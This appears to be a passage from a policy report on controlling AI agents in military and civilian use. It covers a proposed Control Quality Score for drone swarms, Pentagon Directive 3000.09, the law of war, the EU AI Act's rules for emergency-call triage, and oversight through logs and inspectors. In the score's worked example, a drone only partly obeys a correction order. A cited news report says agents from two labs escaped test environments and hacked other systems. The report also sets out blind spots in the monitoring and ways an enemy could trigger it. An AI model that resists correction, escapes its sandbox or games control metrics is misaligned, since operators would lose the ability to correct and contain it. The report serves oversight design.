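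An expiry date is too slow a safeguard if an agent stops following orders mid-mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score that a computer would recalculate throughout an operation. The score combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Measure | How to calculate it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| *n*₁ Interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
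| *n*₂ Correction | The change in behaviour after a correction as a share of the intended change, divided by a target (maximum 1) | 0.6 |
| *n*₃ Beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question, divided by a set maximum | 0.6 |
| *n*₄ Irreversible actions | The unspent share of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
| *n*₅ Synchronisation | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, divided by a set maximum | 0.5 |
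| *n*₆ Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly and act in line with their orders | 0.7 |

The overall score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they need permission for every action. Below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so an agent cannot reason its way around them.

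Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of the drones conclude that a valuable target is nearby. At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40 per cent of the intended change. With a target of 0.6, its correction measure is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. The other measures are 0.91 for interpretation, 0.58 for beliefs, 0.71 for irreversible actions, 0.80 for synchronisation and 1.0 for group coherence. The lowest of the six is 0.58, so the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the supposed valuable target, and by minute 45 the score is back at 0.86.

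Taking the lowest measure is safer than taking the average, which would have been 0.78 at minute 28 and triggered only extra checks. But a single number can still hide the failure that matters most. The 0.58 came from the gap in beliefs (*n*₃). The drone's failure to carry out an order did not affect the score, which would have been the same with a perfect correction measure of 1. Sahoo nevertheless attributes the fall to the order that the drone only partly obeyed.

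Some of the six measures can also stay high despite a serious failure. If an agent understands 49 orders perfectly and completely misreads the fiftieth, its interpretation measure is 0.98, even if the fiftieth was an order to cease fire. If one drone in eight ignores its orders, group coherence is 0.875, still in the normal range. In Sahoo's example, group coherence is still 1.0 at minute 28, although one drone is not doing what the commander ordered.

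The measure for the irreversible-action budget has a different problem. It can rise only if the commander enlarges the budget, because the drones' past actions continue to count against it. It was 0.71 at minute 33 and must have been at least 0.86 at minute 45, because the overall score reached that level. A commander can therefore restore a "normal" score by authorising more irreversible actions, even though the consequences of the earlier ones remain.

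The beliefs measure counts any disagreement as a loss of control, even when the agent is right. If an agent correctly identified an airliner that its operator took for a fighter, the disagreement could lower the score, and a reset might erase the correct answer.

The objection about a single number applies only partly to Sahoo's design, because the commander's screen also displays the six measures and sounds a separate alert for each. However, the automatic restrictions still depend on the combined score. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real agents and that monitoring them could overload operators. An enemy could also lower the score on purpose to trigger the restrictions, limiting the drones without having to shoot them down.

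Parts of the proposal could be useful without the combined score. A budget for irreversible actions would make an agent stop and ask before a series of small steps added up to a commitment nobody had approved. Sahoo also suggests "control probes", which are minor, harmless orders, such as to turn a secondary sensor slightly, that the agent cannot distinguish from routine ones. An agent that ignores a probe gives an early warning. However, the drone in Sahoo's example resisted an order that contradicted its evidence, and it might well have obeyed a probe. Testers would therefore also need to try orders that conflict with what the agent believes, in exercises where disobedience does no harm.

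## Rules and accountability for military and civilian uses

Tests can inform the decision to use an agent, but an official must make that decision, and someone must answer for any resulting harm. The rules depend on the agent's purpose. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve many weapons that choose their own targets, but an agent that only recommends targets can be used without that review. The European Union's AI law does not apply to military systems, but it sets detailed requirements for software that sorts emergency calls.

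### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced the original 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting in which a weapon operates.

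The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads it as calling for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Under this reading, a commander could send a drone to attack radar vehicles in one valley for one hour and let it pick the vehicles. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not support this, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that act without further human input.

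Approval works as follows:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering examine the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
2. The service that owns the weapon tests it under realistic conditions, and lawyers review whether it is legal.
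3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official on the panel. The three confirm that the controls and training let people exercise judgement, and that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings and data.
4. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later differ substantially from what the panel approved, the weapon needs both reviews again.

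The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Several kinds of weapon are exempt without a waiver, including supervised systems that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. For example, a Patriot battery protecting a base from a missile salvo would not need the panel's approval.

It is unclear how often the panel has met. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had ever had to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Either the armed forces had proposed no such weapon in more than six years, or every one they proposed had been covered by the exemptions. By 2023 the Pentagon would not say whether this was still the case. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked it to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive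 does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report waivers to Congress's defence committees.

### How a targeting agent avoids the panel

Agent Network, the Pentagon's targeting system, proposes strikes but does not carry them out. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could treat the agents as office software, exempt from all the directive's rules. It could also treat them as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. That category expressly includes software that points out possible targets and ranks the selected ones. The rules on design, testing and training would then apply, but the panel would still have no role.

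The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement, which makes this classification less secure than it looks. Suppose an agent uses the initiative that Davidovic described to narrow 4,000 detections to three, and an officer picks one. A lawyer could reasonably argue that they selected the target together, a possibility the directive does not address.

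The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. The panel does not have to approve Project Griffin, which is meant to defend the Army's networks, or ECHOTRIBBLE, which is meant to attack other networks, even if an attack could cut off a town's water.

Until June 2026, a 2024 memorandum by President Biden partly filled this gap. Toh and Ayoub explain that it seemed to cover AI that identifies targets. It required agencies to keep a list of high-impact uses and to test them, though officials could waive the safeguards on broad grounds and did not have to show Congress the list. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

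CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring targeting agents under the directive, but the three senior Pentagon officials who would review them are too busy to re-examine an agent every time its supplier releases a new model. They could instead approve an agent's first use and any later change to the kinds of target it handles or to what it may do on its own. Testers could handle routine model updates.

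### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Some of the new rules may never be published, because the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

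Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but that passage does not mention civilians killed by a mistaken strike abroad.

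### Speed against review

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and set the goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth followed it in September with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no law is passed.

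One argument for moving quickly is that the military acquisition system cannot keep pace with technology. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to this problem. The White House memorandum adds that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. A slow process can also harm soldiers if they fight without equipment that would have protected them.

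Toh and Ayoub argue for stronger review. American start-ups sent AI-powered drones to Ukraine that fell short of their advertised range and that simple jamming could disable. In an exercise off California, the US Navy struggled to coordinate drone boats whose software came from two companies, and had to stop for safety reasons. The costliest example is an augmented-reality headset, for which the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion in 2021. A year later, auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept it. By 2023 the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment.

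The headset was not a weapon, and the boats failed in an exercise, where failures should happen. But the headset is a good reason not to treat testing as the main cause of delay, since a few weeks of trials with soldiers at the start might have saved years. Yet the administration has already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office and has proposed reducing the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

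### A commander's duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies whatever software a force uses. The main text on attacks is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
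- choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible;
- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage;
- call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people, so an agent's label of "probable launcher" is only evidence for a commander to weigh. Agents may make the duty to verify more demanding. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a commander whose software can search a list of protected sites in one second has little excuse for skipping the search.

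Commanders can also be criminally responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits AI agents badly because an agent cannot commit a crime. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a well-drilling rig that an agent had reported as a missile launcher. If the strike broke the law, the state is responsible and may owe compensation. But convicting a person of a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. The commander honestly believed the report, and the engineers who built the agent did not know the site existed, so it may be hard to convict any of them.

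Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Nobody has settled whether the drones may pursue the tanks one by one, or whether the officer who approved the original target is responsible for what they hit. Toh and Ayoub add that Directive 3000.09 does not divide responsibility between operators, commanders and developers, and that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address decisions made with AI.

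Honest mistakes in war went unpunished long before AI agents existed, but in an ordinary inquiry investigators can find the analyst who left out a report, ask why, and retrain or discipline that person. When an agent leaves out the report, there is no such analyst to find. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. That rule is clear, but it may place the blame on whoever had the least chance of spotting the error. After the Patriot shoot-down of the F/A-18, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director, although the Army had trained the crew to act as it did.

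A fairer arrangement would also hold someone responsible for decisions made before the agent starts work. A named officer could approve which sources the agent must consult and which checks it must always run. If that officer let the agent rank strikes without consulting the list of protected sites, an inquiry could examine the officer's decision even if no crime had taken place.

### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

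The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. A European army could therefore adopt its own Agent Network without meeting any of the Act's requirements, though the law of war would still apply. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if the same software later helped a civilian agency plan flood relief, the Act would cover that work.

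The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or that dispatch police, firefighters and ambulances or set priorities among them. An agent answering an emergency number clearly qualifies. One answering a non-emergency line probably does too if it decides which calls are urgent, though a regulator or court may have to decide. A wildfire camera that only alerts a dispatcher is less likely to qualify.

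| Duty | Who carries it out | What it means for an agent that sorts calls |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test accuracy | Supplier | Find out which callers it misunderstands, such as people with slurred speech |
| Keep logs | Supplier builds them in; dispatch centre keeps them for at least six months | A reviewer can trace why a call had to wait |
| Human oversight | Supplier designs for it; dispatch centre assigns trained staff | Staff can overrule or stop the agent, and know about automation bias |
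| Assess effects on fundamental rights | Public dispatch centre | The centre considers who could be harmed before first use |
| Report serious incidents | Supplier | The authorities hear within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems in use by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A separate duty to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine has applied since August 2026.

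The delay gives suppliers time to prepare, but a centre that installs a voice agent next year will do so without the high-risk safeguards. American 911 centres have no comparable federal law to wait for, but they could copy the incident rule into their contracts at little cost. The rule would produce a count of the emergencies an agent treated as routine, which none of these centres publishes.

The Act also applies to the laboratories that make the underlying models. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

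### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's answer

A supplier's contract can also restrict how an agent is used. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon moved to end such restrictions by requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was then running on classified networks, rejected changes that would have removed bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

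Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not restrict lawful operations. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) differs slightly, describing Anthropic as insisting on stricter guardrails instead of defending existing ones. Both accounts may be right, since Claude was already in use on some systems while the Pentagon was preparing to add it to another.

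The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and related actions were "illegal and baseless". The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal, which already offered Gemini, and in October Palantir said Anthropic's AI had been replaced.

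The June memorandum makes the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Under another clause, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

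### Company or government?

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company may also set its limits for commercial reasons or change them without explanation, and it knows little about the classified operations it would be restricting. If a supplier could switch off a targeting system during a battle, soldiers might die because of a contract dispute.

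That last argument does not apply to a limit both sides accept before work begins. A buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Declining to sell a product for a particular use is an ordinary business decision. Punishing a company for it may also discourage other suppliers from admitting their models' weaknesses, which they often know better than anyone else.

An "any lawful use" standard also protects people only as far as the law does. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, beyond the law of war, is a directive that the executive branch can rewrite or waive on its own. Congress is also part of elected government, but it has so far left most of these choices to the Pentagon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that a law guaranteeing people a central role in decisions to use force is "a great example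 of a place where Congress could make a difference".

Congress is the right body to set such limits, because its rules would bind every supplier and still apply if the government changed contractors. Company terms are a weak substitute because they differ between firms, the public may never see them, and a supplier can hardly check compliance on a network it cannot access. But they are still worth having while the law sets so few limits, and a company should be free to insist on them when it signs a contract.

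### Logs, incident reports and inspectors

Whoever sets the limits, someone has to check whether people and agents keep to them. The present means of review vary widely between uses.

| Use | Review that exists | What is missing in public |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence | Accident boards; the Pentagon's testing office | A count of near misses |
| Planning with Thunderforge | Officers' review of each plan | Full results of the tests its supplier advertises |
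| Targeting with Agent Network | Testing and oversight that the Pentagon has promised | Error rates and a record of incidents |
| The Army's cyber agents | An internal board; the audit trail required for Project Griffin | Totals of actions and corrections; any record from ECHOTRIBBLE's self-deleting agents |
| Company security centres | Network logs and analysts' checks | A shared record of wrong shutdowns |
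| Disaster mapping | Benchmarks; an analyst's check, where there is an analyst | Independent trials of products |
| Wildfire cameras | CAL FIRE's counts; PG&E's test of other products | A count of missed fires |
| Emergency phone lines | Staff review of reports and calls; in the EU, the high-risk rules from December 2027 | The rate of missed emergencies |

A Senate committee's draft of the next annual defence act would fill some of the gaps in the military rules by requiring autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can obtain all the data it needs from suppliers' proprietary systems, so contracts would have to guarantee access. A targeting agent's records would also need to cover the sources it skipped.

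The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate House Armed Services Committee proposal would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than disasters. American aviation has collected such reports since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish the pilots who report. But a report helps only if someone has to act on it. Patriot's problems with identifying friendly aircraft appeared in many training exercises before 2003, and nobody fixed them.

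Independent inspectors could examine targeting agents without delaying strikes. At the Iran campaign's average pace of 342 targets a day, two inspectors could draw ten cases at random each day and spend an hour on each, looking for evidence the agent had left out. After 38 days they would have reviewed 380 cases. If none contained a decisive omission, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such omissions was below about 1 in 125 (3 ÷ 380). Across 13,000 targets, a rate just under that could still mean about 100 bad strikes, so a command that wanted stronger assurance would need more inspectors. The inspectors should report to someone other than the commander whose strikes they review, preferably an inspector general or the GAO, which works for Congress.

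Legislators already have some tools for overseeing military AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models it uses. For 2027, the Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. It would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. The same bill would permit a robotic and autonomous systems command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Because the Pentagon wants this command, Congress could attach conditions on testing and reporting to it. The final act may change or drop any of the 2027 provisions.

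Secrecy limits how legislators can use such powers. The Pentagon's lists of AI systems are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. In June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth what was going into the new version of Directive 3000.09, and had received no reply about a week later. A law requiring the Pentagon to send the defence committees each revision, the number of senior reviews and a report of every serious incident within a fixed time would make their scrutiny less dependent on its goodwill.
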